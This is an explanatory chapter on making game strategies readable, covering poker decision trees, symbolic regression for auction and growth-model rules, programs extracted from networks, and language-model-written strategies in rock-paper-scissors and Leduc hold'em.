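Quantities with a natural order work better. The most useful is *equity*, the probability of winning plus half the probability of a tie. Two kings have an equity of 82.5% against a random hand before the shared cards appear. But two hands with the same equity can have different prospects, since one may be reliably average while the other will become either very good or worthless. A second set of numbers can describe this difference by giving the equity the hand will have after the next cards if they are among the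 worst 10%, 20% and so on.

A program for two-player no-limit hold'em uses these features in its decision trees. Before the flop (the first three shared cards), it describes a situation with 35 numbers: the current equity, ten values for each of the three later betting rounds, and the amount the opponent has bet in each of the four rounds. Its designers first ran a version of CFR that treated hands with the same features as identical. They then trained a separate tree for each betting round to copy the resulting average strategy. An integer-programming method chose all of a tree's splits together, as Vos and Verwer's method does, but it aimed to match the computed strategy.

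The test was 150,000 games against Slumbot, a hold'em program that had won the most recent Annual Computer Poker Competition for this game. The optimised trees beat it, but trees of the same depth grown one split at a time lost, so choosing the splits together made a difference. A neural network trained on the same data did best, winning nearly $5 per game where the compulsory opening bet was $100.

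These trees are up to 15 questions deep, so a single one can have 32,768 leaves. People can follow one branch at a time but can't learn the whole tree. One branch, used before the flop, covers hands that do very well with good shared cards but usually lose with slightly poor ones. The program folds if the opponent has bet more than a certain amount ($400 or $1,000, depending on the branch) and otherwise bets its whole stack of $20,000. An opponent who had studied this branch might wait for a very good hand and call. A match against a fixed opponent like Slumbot wouldn't reveal this weakness.

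Most of the questions also require numbers that a player can only estimate. To find the future equities after the flop, a program goes through all 1,081 possible pairs of remaining shared cards. An experienced player may have a rough sense of these equities, but can hardly tell whether their 30th percentile is above or below 43%.

### A tree that produces mixtures

The trees by Wang and colleagues for copying a hold'em solver use a structure they call the *Mixed-Strategy Decision Tree*. An ordinary tree sends each hand down one branch. This one divides a hand's probability among up to three branches at every node, and each leaf names a single action. The probability of an action is the total that arrives at its leaves:

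π(a) = Σ over leaves with action a of (product of the branch probabilities on the way to the leaf)

A tree whose leaves each name a single action can still produce a mixed strategy by splitting a hand's probability between branches. Suppose the first node sends 80% of the probability to the left, and the next node sends three quarters of that to a leaf marked "bet". If all other routes end in "check", the player bets 60% of the time and checks 40%.

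The training data came from a commercial solver whose strategies are within 0.3% of the pot of an equilibrium. The data include more than 250 million decisions with two players left in the hand and cover all 1,755 strategically different flops. Each decision comes with 156 numbers describing the shared cards, the two ranges and the player's hand. The most readable tree can use only five of these numbers at each node. It has four levels and three branches per node, giving 40 nodes and 81 leaves.

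Wang and colleagues first tried a softer approach that only penalised the use of many inputs. The resulting tree was more accurate, but many inputs kept a small influence, so a list of the most important ones didn't fully explain a decision. For the strict version, they trained a neural network on 50 of the inputs, copied it into a tree with more powerful nodes, and then restricted each node to its five best inputs.

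The table shows what the strict limit costs. The softer trees may use every input.

| Measure | Softer tree | Five inputs per node |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance in hold'em, divided by the number of actions | 0.057 | 0.087 |
| Local value gap | 0.21% of the pot | 0.44% of the pot |
| Value loss per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | 7.8 | 20.7 |
| Exploitability in an endgame with a small pot | 0.13% of the pot | 0.34% of the pot |
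| Exploitability in an endgame with a large pot | 0.15% of the pot | 0.35% of the pot |

The tree with a distance of 0.031, mentioned earlier, could use all 156 inputs without a penalty and had a local value gap of only 0.12%.

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the two trees have the same structure and differ only in the number of inputs. These rows come from the two small endgames mentioned earlier, which begin after the last shared card. The strict limit more than doubles exploitability, but 0.35% of the pot is still small. A neural-network version of CFR, trained for 800 rounds on the same endgames, had an exploitability of 0.86% and 0.36%. But Wang and colleagues adjusted their trees to reduce exploitability in these two endgames, so the figures don't show how well such a tree would do in a new endgame. Nobody has computed the exploitability of the tree for the whole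 game.

### Explaining a hand by contrast

A path through the tree lists the numbers that affected a decision, but it doesn't show which change would have led to a different one. To find out, a program compares the hand with others in the same situation:

1. It keeps the shared cards and the betting fixed and looks for other hands that the solver plays clearly differently and the tree sends down a different path.
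2. It finds the first node at which the two paths separate.
3. It compares the five inputs at that node and turns the difference into a short rule in words.

In one example, the shared cards are 8, 6 and 5, and a player with a ten and a nine faces a raise. The player has no pair, but a seven would complete a straight. The solver calls 63% of the time and raises 37%. Given only this situation, the language model GPT-5.5 folded 88% of the time. The program then compared the hand with a jack and a four, which the solver always folds, and with several hands that the solver continues to play. The comparison pointed to the strength of the draw, the hand's expected value and its equity relative to the range. With this information, the model called 59% of the time and raised 41%.

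Wang and colleagues ran such tests with eight language-model set-ups, asking each to predict the solver's mixture for hands whose solution it hadn't seen. They also ran a smaller test in Liar's Dice, with two hidden three-sided dice per player. The table shows the average L1 distance from the solver's mixture, divided by the number of actions.

| Information given to the language model | Hold'em | Liar's Dice |
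|---|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| The same, plus the tree's numerical inputs | 0.256 | 0.171 |
| The hand's path through the tree | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| The path and the contrasting hands | 0.100 | 0.105 |

In hold'em, the contrast cut the error by more than half, and the models predicted the most likely action correctly 76% of the time, up from 57%. The numbers alone made predictions worse, probably because the models couldn't identify which ones mattered. In Liar's Dice, the numbers made almost no difference, and adding the contrast to the path helped less than in hold'em. A player in Liar's Dice has only six possible hands, so the program has few good comparisons available.

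Some of the hold'em averages are based on few answers. With the contrasting hands, three of the eight set-ups gave usable answers for only 15, 29 and 68 of the 100 test hands. The missing answers probably don't explain the advantage over the path alone, which was almost the same (0.170 against 0.100) when Wang and colleagues compared only hands with usable answers in both conditions.

The published sample prompt is easier than the test was supposed to be. The test's rules require the solution for every hand shown to differ from the hidden one by a distance of at least 0.20. In the sample, the model has to predict the play for the king and nine of diamonds, but the prompt includes the solver's mixture for the king and nine of hearts, which is identical to the hidden one. The model identified the similarity and gave nearly the same mixture.

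The model's explanation was also wrong. Under its rule, a player should bet a hand led by a ten, because it is too weak to win without betting, and check a hand led by a king. The rule relied on an input called "kicker", which was 0.57 for a ten and an eight and 0.64 for a king and a nine. These values are 8/14 and 9/14, so the input measures the lower card, not the higher one. The rule also conflicts with an example in the same prompt, where the solver bets a king and a six 59% of the time. And "bet" and "check" exaggerate the difference between the first two hands, since the solver bets the ten and eight 60% of the time and the king and nine 41%. So a prediction can be accurate even when the stated rule would mislead someone who applied it to other hands.

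### What a player at the table would need

The tree is also harder to use than its size suggests. At each node, a player would have to weigh five numbers, turn the result into probabilities for three branches, and then repeat this on every branch that still has a noticeable share of the probability. A computer can do this easily, but it would be hard for a person to do during a hand.

The larger problem is that some of the inputs come from the solver. A player can see others directly, such as the lower card or whether the hand could become a flush, and has to guess those that depend on the opponent's range. One of the solver's inputs is the expected value of folding minus that of calling, and a player who knew this number could choose between the two without a tree. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their system as a tool for analysing hands afterwards, and suggest that a separate model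 could estimate the missing values during play.

In the smaller experiments, on the two endgames and Liar's Dice, Wang and colleagues relied less on the solver. They removed the values of individual actions from the inputs, and the trees still came fairly close to the equilibrium. In Liar's Dice, 17 numbers were enough. They described the bids so far, the player's own dice, the chance of winning and the opponent's likely dice. A person could count most of these, but not the opponent's likely dice, which depend on how often the opponent would have made the same bids with each of the other possible rolls.

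## Formulas found by symbolic regression

Ganzfried and Chiswick wrote down several possible forms for their poker formula and fitted the numbers in each. In *symbolic regression*, a program searches for both the form and the numbers. It starts from a table of points, such as situations and a solver's action in each, and looks for a short formula that reproduces them. This suits strategies whose actions are quantities, such as bids or savings. A decision tree can only approximate a smoothly rising bid with a series of flat steps.

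### Bidding half the value

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose two bidders each know what the item is worth to them, and these values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the opponent always bids half their value, a bid of b (up to 1/2) wins with probability 2b. The expected profit for a bidder with value v is then 2b(v − b), which is highest at b = v/2. When both bidders bid half their value, neither can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

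A solver would produce this strategy as a list of points, such as a bid of 0.1 for a value of 0.2 and a bid of 0.45 for a value of 0.9. Symbolic regression easily recovers v/2 from these points, because v/2 is one of the shortest formulas and fits them all.

### How the search works

The program stores each formula as an *expression tree*, with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the ends. The tree for v/2 has a division at the top, with v and 2 below it. Most programs improve these trees by *genetic programming*, which imitates natural selection. According to *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022), researchers generally credit John Koza with introducing symbolic regression, although others had automated the search for formulas since the 1970s.

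A version by Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, works like this:

1. The program generates up to 1,000 random formulas from a list of allowed operations, variables and numbers.
2. It scores each formula. For copying a computed strategy, the score is usually the average squared error.
3. It picks pairs of good formulas and swaps a branch of one with a branch of the other (*crossover*).
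4. It copies the best formulas of each size, changes their numbers at random by about 10%, and keeps a copy if it scores better (*mutation*).
5. It simplifies some formulas, for example by replacing 0.3 + 0.2 with 0.5.
6. It adds new random formulas, which make up 30% of each generation, and returns to step 2.

Crossover can combine useful parts of two poor formulas. For example, swapping the 0.1 in v/2 + 0.1 with the 0.02/v in v − 0.02/v gives v/2 + 0.02/v and v − 0.1. In many other programs, mutation also replaces whole branches, and a separate method such as least squares fits the numbers.

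Without a limit on size, the formulas tend to grow, because extra terms can always fit a few more points. To limit this, the program can minimise error + λ × size, where λ again sets how heavily size is penalised. Hein and colleagues count a variable, a number, an addition or a multiplication as 1, a division as 2 and an "if" as 5, and users can change these weights to suit what they find readable. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Quantitative and Formal Models in Social Science* (Balla, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses separate penalties for functions, adjustable numbers and mismatched units. Many programs avoid choosing λ by returning the most accurate formula of each size, which gives a Pareto front between size and accuracy.

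### Adding a reserve price

Now suppose the seller refuses bids below a reserve price of 0.2. Bidders with lower values stay out. Let b(v) be the equilibrium bid for higher values. A bidder who bids as if their value were w wins with probability w, for an expected profit of w(v − b(w)). At equilibrium, w = v has to be the best choice. Setting the derivative to zero shows that v × b(v) must grow at rate v, so v × b(v) = v²/2 + c for some constant c. A bidder with a value of exactly 0.2 bids 0.2, which makes c = 0.02. The equilibrium bid is therefore

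b(v) = (v² + 0.04) / (2v) = v/2 + 0.02/v

For values from 0.2 to 1, the table shows the best formula of each size that uses only the four basic operations, along with the old rule v/2. Typical error again means root mean squared error.

| Formula | Nodes | Typical error | Values with a bid below the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1 | 0.098 | none |
| v/2 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.548v | 3 | 0.032 | 0.2 to 0.36 |
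| 0.087 + 0.422v | 5 | 0.008 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| v/2 + 0.02/v | 7 | 0 | none |

At v = 1, the rule v/2 gives a bid of 0.50, which is only 0.02 too low. But for values between 0.2 and 0.4, the bid is below the reserve, so the bidder never wins. Against an equilibrium opponent, the rule reduces average profit by 4.8%, and about three quarters of this loss comes from that range. Bidding the larger of v/2 and 0.2 whenever the item is worth at least 0.2 cuts the loss to 2.1%.

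The straight line has a much smaller error than v/2 but, like v/2, gives bids that are too low to win for values just above the reserve. Squared error penalizes a bid of 0.19 only slightly more than one of 0.20, but the seller accepts only the higher bid. The constant bid of 0.34 clears the reserve, but a bidder who values the item at less than 0.34 would pay more than it is worth to them.

Even the exact formula doesn't show that 0.02 is half the square of the reserve, so a reader can't tell from it that the number should be 0.045 if the seller raises the reserve to 0.3. To find the general rule, a researcher would have to solve the auction for several reserve prices and include the reserve r as a variable in the search. The search could then find (v² + r²)/(2v).

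Losing detail can also be useful. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) copied a rule for choosing an auction's winner into tiny networks. This smoothed out small flaws that could have made a bidder lose by bidding more.

### Neural networks and language models as guides

Random changes waste a lot of time on useless formulas. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen and Mundhenk (2019) trained a neural network to propose formulas. The program scores the proposals and adjusts the network to make good ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the average score, but a search needs only one good formula, so they trained the network to raise the scores of its best proposals. Their method recovered exact formulas more often than several other methods, including Eureqa, a commercial program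 they considered the gold standard.

Newer programs use language models. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes IdeaSearchFitter, in which a language model first explains in words why a certain kind of formula might fit and then writes one down. A second model call puts the formula into a standard form. The program fits the formula's constants, scores the result and shows the language model the best ideas so far before the next round.

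Song and colleagues tested this on 120 problems with known formulas, giving each method about the same running time. The table shows how many formulas each method recovered exactly, apart from an added or multiplied constant. Noise levels are relative to the spread of the data.

| Method | No noise | 0.1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaSearchFitter | 82.5% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AI-Feynman (looks for patterns common in physics) | 53.3% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
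| PySR (genetic programming) | 48.3% | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| Operon (genetic programming) | 20.8% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

The advantage would probably be smaller for a new game. The test problems are mostly physics formulas, and the language model was given the names and units of the variables, so some of its answers may be memorized textbook formulas.

Operon's results show that a program can fit data well without finding the true formula. Virgolin and Pissis report that Operon was the best at finding accurate formulas in SRBench, a comparison of more than 20 algorithms and 250 data sets. Yet it recovered only a fifth of the formulas here, even when the data had no noise.

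### Why no method is fast and complete

Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is *NP-hard*. A fast method that always found the best formula could therefore be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which no fast method is known. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

The proof uses a simple puzzle, which is to decide whether you can reach a target by adding up given whole numbers, using each as often as you like. With 6, 10 and 15, you can reach 31 but not 29. With many large numbers, the puzzle becomes very hard. It becomes a symbolic regression problem if the data set has a single point, with inputs 6, 10 and 15 and output 29, and formulas can use only addition. Some formula fits that point perfectly if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

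Real searches can also add an arbitrary constant, which would make this data set trivial. Virgolin and Pissis therefore add a second point at which all inputs and the output are zero. Any formula that fits this point must have a constant of zero, so the puzzle is as hard as before. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, reached the same conclusion with a different proof, which starts from a hard problem about networks.

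These results concern the worst case. With one variable and at most seven nodes, as in the auction, a computer can try every form. For larger problems, existing methods either search all of a restricted set of formulas or search a broad set without a guarantee, so a short formula may still exist if a broad search fails.

### Formulas for policies

Besides setting bids, formulas can control machines. Hein and colleagues had in mind equipment such as gas turbines, where trying out a bad policy is expensive. Their program first trains a neural network on past records to predict how the system will react. It then tests each candidate formula in this simulated system and scores the formula by its total reward.

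They compared this direct search with fitting formulas to the actions of a good neural-network policy on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and running a simulated industrial plant. The formulas chosen by reward performed better than those fitted to the network's actions, much as directly optimised trees often beat VIPER's. But the direct search relies on a simulated system, and a formula can score well by exploiting errors in the simulation.

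*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) describes a typical way to copy a policy as a formula. The method takes random situations from the record of the policy's training and uses PySR to fit formulas to the policy's actions. Basic arithmetic was enough, since adding functions such as tanh made the formulas longer without clearly improving the rewards. Like any copy of recorded play, such a formula can fail in situations outside the record.

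Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to generate policies as short formulas. Across eight control tasks, these formulas had a better average rank and reward than seven leading methods that train neural networks. The formulas may not have won every task, but the averages show that a policy can be readable without performing worse on problems of this kind.

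### Formulas for the value of a situation

Another approach is to find a formula for V(s), the expected payoff from situation s onwards, and derive the policy from it. The player uses a model to work out where each action leads and picks the action with the best total of immediate reward and later value. The right V satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a, r is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards.

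Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, tried three ways to find such a formula. The direct method searches for a formula that makes both sides of the equation agree. *Value iteration* starts with V = 0, computes the right-hand side from the old formula, fits a new formula to the results, and repeats this 50 times. *Policy iteration* uses the old formula only to choose the best action in each situation, then looks for a new formula that matches the rewards of those actions.

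The table shows how many of 30 runs found a formula that succeeded from every starting position, using one of their two search programs.

| Task | Direct | Policy iteration | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control a motor's speed despite friction | 11 | 22 | 30 |
| Swing up a pendulum and balance it | 0 | 27 | 28 |
| Do the same with a double pendulum | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The direct method probably failed because V appears on both sides of the equation, so changing the formula also changes the target it is fitted to. The iterative methods turn the problem into a series of ordinary fits, but they rarely solved the double pendulum, where a single run took about a day.

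A good fit to the Bellman equation didn't guarantee good control. In the motor task, the median error was 0.02 for policy iteration and 2.57 for value iteration, yet value iteration succeeded more often. One possible reason is that decisions depend only on differences in value. Adding 50 to V everywhere changes no decision, but with γ = 0.95 it creates a Bellman error of 2.5.

Kubalík and colleagues call their formulas compact and human-readable. The printed one for the pendulum has 100 adjustable numbers, compared with 3,791 and 122,101 in two neural-network alternatives. But it fills about ten lines. One of its 16 terms, with x₁ for the angle and x₂ for the speed, is

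0.3 × √((1.1x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 3.3)² + 1)

A mathematician can differentiate this formula, but a reader would have to evaluate all of it for each of 11 possible actions to find out which way to push the pendulum.

### Rules inferred from people's play

Symbolic regression can also start from the decisions of people, whose strategies nobody has computed. Duffy and Engle-Warnick (2002), in *Using Symbolic Regression to Infer Strategies from Experimental Data*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Each responder made 40 decisions, each with a randomly chosen partner.

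The program searched for a separate rule for each responder. Rules could use "if", "and", "or", "not" and comparisons, as well as the current proposal, the last three proposals and responses, and the round number. A rule's score was the number of the person's decisions it reproduced. One possible rule is to reject if the proposer keeps more than $5, and otherwise accept. Another is to accept if the round is before 30 and the proposer keeps less than $7, and otherwise reject.

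Crossover between these two rules can have strange results. If the test "keeps more than $5" replaces "before round 30", the second rule accepts only when the proposer keeps exactly $6. Selection would normally remove such a rule, but only if the person's decisions contradict it, and many different rules can fit forty decisions. For instance, if a responder never received a proposal in which the proposer kept $6, the data can't show whether their limit was $5 or $6.

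In *I Can't Think With All This Noise* (1999), Warnick built a model in which the players themselves use symbolic regression to infer their opponents' strategies and then play a best response. Players who could build more complicated rules earned significantly more, but even a small amount of noise in the records of past actions could remove this advantage.

### A test case from economics

Economists increasingly use neural networks to compute equilibria of models with many households, firms and random shocks. The networks replace tables that would be impossibly large. For instance, *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) uses them in a climate model. Researchers often check these methods first on the Brock-Mirman growth model because they know its exact solution.

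Each year, the economy in this model produces Y = zK^α, where K is its capital, z is its randomly changing productivity, and α is between 0 and 1. A planner divides this output between consumption C and capital for next year, K′. Old capital wears out completely within a year. People's satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, and they discount each later year by a factor β. The best plan has to satisfy the *Euler equation*, under which moving a little consumption from this year to the next brings no gain:

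1/C = β E[α z′ K′^(α−1) / C′]

Here E is the expected value, and a prime marks next year's quantities. If the planner always saves a share s of output, then C′ = (1 − s)z′K′^α, and next year's productivity z′ cancels, leaving 1/C = αβ / ((1 − s)K′). Substituting C = (1 − s)Y and K′ = sY gives s = αβ. With α = 1/3 and β = 0.96, the planner should save 32% of output every year, however rich or productive the economy is.

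A *deep equilibrium net* learns this without training on known solutions. As Scheidegger (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, the network takes K and z and outputs a savings share. The program simulates the economy, measures how far the results violate the Euler equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. The network for this model in *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) has two layers of 32 units, or about 1,200 weights, while the exact rule needs only one number, 0.32.

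This makes the model a natural test for symbolic regression. A researcher could train the network, record its savings in many situations, and see whether a search finds the exact rule. No published study appears to have extracted formulas from equilibrium networks in this way. In the closest work, Balla and colleagues recovered the equation of the Solow-Swan growth model from artificial data. That model assumes a fixed savings rate, so the recovered equation describes how capital grows rather than how people decide what to save.

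The form of the data would strongly affect such a test. If the search receives savings shares, the answer is a constant. If it receives consumption, the answer is 0.68zK^(1/3), which it can find only if powers are among the allowed operations. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička (2025), in *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space*, solve the same model with a network that receives past productivity shocks instead of current capital. With those inputs, the exact rule becomes an endless sum:

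ln K′ = constant + ln z + (1/3) ln z₋₁ + (1/9) ln z₋₂ + …

where z₋₁ is last year's productivity. So the same strategy can be one number, a short product or an infinite series.

Suppose the search can use only addition and multiplication. When z = 1, capital settles at about 0.18, and a good straight-line rule near this point is C = 0.256 + 0.708K. If capital is between 0.1 and 0.3, the rule is within 4% of the right consumption. But if a disaster reduces capital to 0.01, the rule sets consumption at 0.263, which is more than the 0.215 the economy produces.

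### When to expect a true formula

Both the auction and the growth model have short solutions because of special assumptions. In the auction, every value is equally likely, so the probability of winning is v. In the growth model, productivity cancels out. Scheidegger notes that the growth model no longer has an exact solution with most other measures of satisfaction, if capital lasts longer than a year, or if production follows a different kind of formula. In those cases, a search would still return a list of formulas, but they would only interpolate between the computed points.

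If the list contains the true formula, the error should drop to the level of the solver's own errors at that formula's length, and longer formulas should barely improve on it. If the error keeps falling slowly as the formulas grow, the search is probably approximating a curve that has no short formula. Errors in the computed strategy can hide the drop. In Song and colleagues' test, noise of 0.1% lowered PySR's recovery rate from 48% to 34%. A network's errors can be even more misleading than random noise, because they vary smoothly and a longer formula can fit them.

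Changing the game's parameters is a stronger test. If 0.32 in the savings rule is αβ, solving the model again with β = 0.90 should give a rule of the same form with 0.30 in place of 0.32. A formula that only interpolates the solution usually needs a different form after the change, or numbers with no clear relation to the game.

A researcher can also check a formula directly against the equilibrium condition, even in situations the search didn't use. For an auction, this means computing the best response to the formula at every value. For the growth model, it means substituting the formula into the Euler equation at very low and very high levels of capital. The straight-line rule fails this check at K = 0.01 because it leaves negative capital for the next year.

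Strategies with thresholds need more than one formula. In the auction with a reserve, bidders with values v below 0.2 stay out and the others bid (v² + 0.04)/(2v). A single smooth formula fitted to all values would blur this boundary, so it is better to split the data at 0.2 and fit each part separately.

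## Strategies written as programs

A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. That is enough for a planner who should save 32% of output every year, but a player who meets the same opponent a thousand times can gain by learning from earlier rounds. Researchers who want a readable strategy that learns this way usually write it as a program or have a computer write one.

### What a program can express

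Programs have three features that trees and formulas lack. One is memory. A decision tree can use the opponent's last throw in rock-paper-scissors if someone includes it as an input. But suppose the rule is to look at the opponent's last three throws, find what the opponent has most often thrown after that sequence, and beat it. There are 27 possible sequences, and the player needs a running count of what followed each one. A program can create these counts and update them during the match.

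A program can also use a loop, which repeats a step until some condition holds. To find the nearest apple on a map, it can check all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. The same few lines work on any map, whereas a decision tree would need new questions for each one.

Programs can also have named subroutines. A poker program can calculate its chance of winning in one subroutine and use the result in several decisions, so a reader has to understand the calculation only once. But a subroutine's name doesn't affect what it does, so one called "bluff" might do something else.

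### Program search before language models

In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues published a method that uses a neural network to find such programs. A researcher first designs a programming language for the task with only a few operations, such as arithmetic, "if" and averages of recent sensor readings. The computer trains a network to do the task well. It then makes small changes to a program and keeps those that bring the program's actions closer to the network's. As in DAGGER, the network labels the situations that the program reaches in its own play. In a car-racing simulator, the programs were slower than the network but steered more smoothly and handled unfamiliar tracks better.

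Other researchers used self-play instead of a teacher, in games such as MicroRTS, a simplified war game in which players gather resources and fight in real time. According to Sadmine (2024), these methods compute a series of approximate best responses, each a program written to beat earlier ones. Because there are so many possible programs, Sadmine had a language model write the starting ones. In *From Code to Play*, Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues also let language models propose edits to the programs.

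### Finite-state machines

A program with a very small memory can be written as a *finite-state machine*, a list of states with an action for each and rules for moving between them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, "stay silent until the other player betrays you, then always betray" needs two states. The player starts in the first state and stays silent there, then moves to the second after the other player betrays them and betrays in every round from then on.

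Researchers can extract such machines from *recurrent networks*, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as their memory. Koul, Greydanus and Fern described a way to do this in 2018:

1. Round each number in the memory to one of three values, and retrain the network so that it still plays well.
2. Let the network play, and record which combination of values follows which after each observation.
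3. Merge the combinations that lead to the same behaviour.

Sixty-four numbers that each take one of three values have 3⁶⁴ possible combinations, but the network may use only a few of them. Koul and colleagues extracted a machine with three memory states that plays Atari Pong perfectly. The recording contains only the state changes that occurred during play, so the machine may have no instruction for an observation that never came up.

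### Code-Space Response Oracles

Large language models can write whole programs in ordinary programming languages, so researchers no longer have to design a small language for each game. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, used this at Google DeepMind to replace the neural networks in PSRO, the method that builds up a population of policies by repeatedly adding a best response. Their version, CSRO, works like this:

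1. Start with one simple program.
2. Play all programs in the population against one another, and solve the resulting table of payoffs as a small game. The solution is a mixture of programs.
3. Give a language model the rules of the game, the format its code must have, and either the code of the opponents in the mixture or a summary of what they do. Ask it for a program that beats the mixture.
4. Test the new program against the mixture. If it isn't good enough, show the model the result and ask for a better version.
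5. Add the program to the population and return to step 2.

Repeated rock-paper-scissors shows why memory matters. Suppose a match lasts 1,000 rounds and the population consists of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". The solution is to pick one of them at random before the match and use it throughout. No program without memory can beat this mixture on average. But a program that plays whatever beats the opponent's previous throw breaks even on average in the first round and wins the other 999.

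Hennes and colleagues compared three versions of step 4. The simplest skips the step and accepts the first program. *Linear refinement* revises the program up to ten times but stops as soon as it no longer loses to the mixture. This test is easy to pass, since every program that the mixture uses breaks even against the mixture, so a copy of one of them would pass. The most thorough version uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies many programs in parallel and favours those with high scores.

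All three ran for 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Newer models would probably write stronger programs.

### Results in rock-paper-scissors

The test opponents were 43 programs that people had written for two international competitions. Some are trivial, such as one that always throws rock, while the competition winners combine many ways of predicting the opponent. A match has 1,000 throws, and a player's result is its wins minus its losses. The table gives each player's average result against all 43 programs and its result against its worst opponent. For CSRO, the player is the final mixture of programs.

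| Player | Average result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | −25.2 |
| CSRO with linear refinement, shown the code of five opponents | 159.8 | −37.7 |
| CSRO without refinement, shown summaries | 130.2 | −66.7 |
| CSRO without refinement, shown nothing about opponents | 135.3 | −614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | −423.2 |
| Language model choosing every throw (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | −67.2 |
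| ContRM, a regret-minimising player from earlier research | 164.8 | −16.3 |

Information about the opponents made the biggest difference. Without it, the programs still beat weak bots but lost very heavily to at least one strong one. Among the CSRO versions, AlphaEvolve had the least bad worst result but won the least. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the mixture over time, so the search stops rewarding new programs for exploiting them. The ranking is uncertain because AlphaEvolve's worst result varied a lot between runs (25.2 ± 20.3).

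The best way to present opponents to the model is also unclear. With linear refinement, limiting the prompt to the five most used opponents cut the worst loss from 83 to 38 when they were presented as code, but raised it from 32 to 185 when they were presented as summaries.

CSRO's large lead over neural PSRO is weak evidence of its strength, because a player who throws at random breaks even on average and so beats neural PSRO too. ContRM, a harder comparison, did better than every CSRO version in the table on both measures. However, CSRO's finished programs need no model calls to run, whereas the language-model player needs 1,000 per match. Producing the whole population with linear refinement takes at most about 220 calls.

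### Reading the best rock-paper-scissors program

The single best program averaged 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Hennes and colleagues picked the program after testing on the same bots. Mixtures produced with the same settings averaged 167.7.

They print the program, which has about 340 lines, and present it as an example of a strategy that people can inspect. It contains 32 predictors, each of which guesses the opponent's next throw:

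- Eight look for what the opponent has usually thrown after its own last one, two, three and up to eight throws.
- Eleven guess that the opponent will repeat its throw from a fixed number of rounds ago, between two and twelve.
- Seven use other simple patterns, such as the opponent's most common throw or its usual reaction to the program's last throw.
- Six guess what the opponent expects the program to throw, and assume that it will try to beat that.

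Every predictor has a score, which the program multiplies by 0.985 after each round and raises by 1 if the guess was right. Recent rounds therefore count more, and a round loses half its influence after about 46 more rounds. In the long run, a predictor that is right with probability p has a score of about

p / (1 − 0.985) ≈ 67p

The program raises each predictor's score to the fifth power, adds up the results as votes for each throw, and plays whatever beats the throw with the most votes. A predictor that is right half the time gets 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as many votes as one that is right a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. One that is right 90% of the time gets 2.7⁵ ≈ 143 times as many, so it can outvote all 31 others even if they agree.

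A programmer can understand the whole program in an hour or so, which isn't possible with a network's weights. But nobody could use it to play without a computer, because they would have to update all 32 predictors after every throw, and the predictor that looks back eight throws distinguishes 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences. Working out the program's next throw by hand is about as hard as working out a small network's.

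The explanations in the code also need checking. One predictor is meant to identify how the opponent is predicting the program. It picks whichever of five models has best predicted the opponent, and assumes that the opponent uses the same kind of model. There is no general reason for this to be true, and the program never tests it directly. The voting gives the program some protection, because a predictor that keeps guessing wrong loses its votes.

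Hennes and colleagues don't report a worst result for this program. Apart from its first throw, it uses randomness only to break ties. An opponent with a copy of the code could run the same calculations and often predict the next throw, so the program's exploitability is probably far higher than matches against the 43 bots could show.

### Results in Leduc hold'em

In the poker experiment, each match was 100 hands of Leduc hold'em. There were only three test opponents. One played a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+, a faster version of CFR. The other two were very simple, with one always calling and the other folding whenever it could. The table shows the average result per match in chips.

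| Player | Against CFR+ | Against "always call" | Against "always fold" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| CSRO with linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
| CSRO without refinement | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

CSRO with AlphaEvolve won more than CFR+ on average because it took far more from the player who always calls. Two of the three opponents were extremely weak, so the average favours players that adapt to exploit them.

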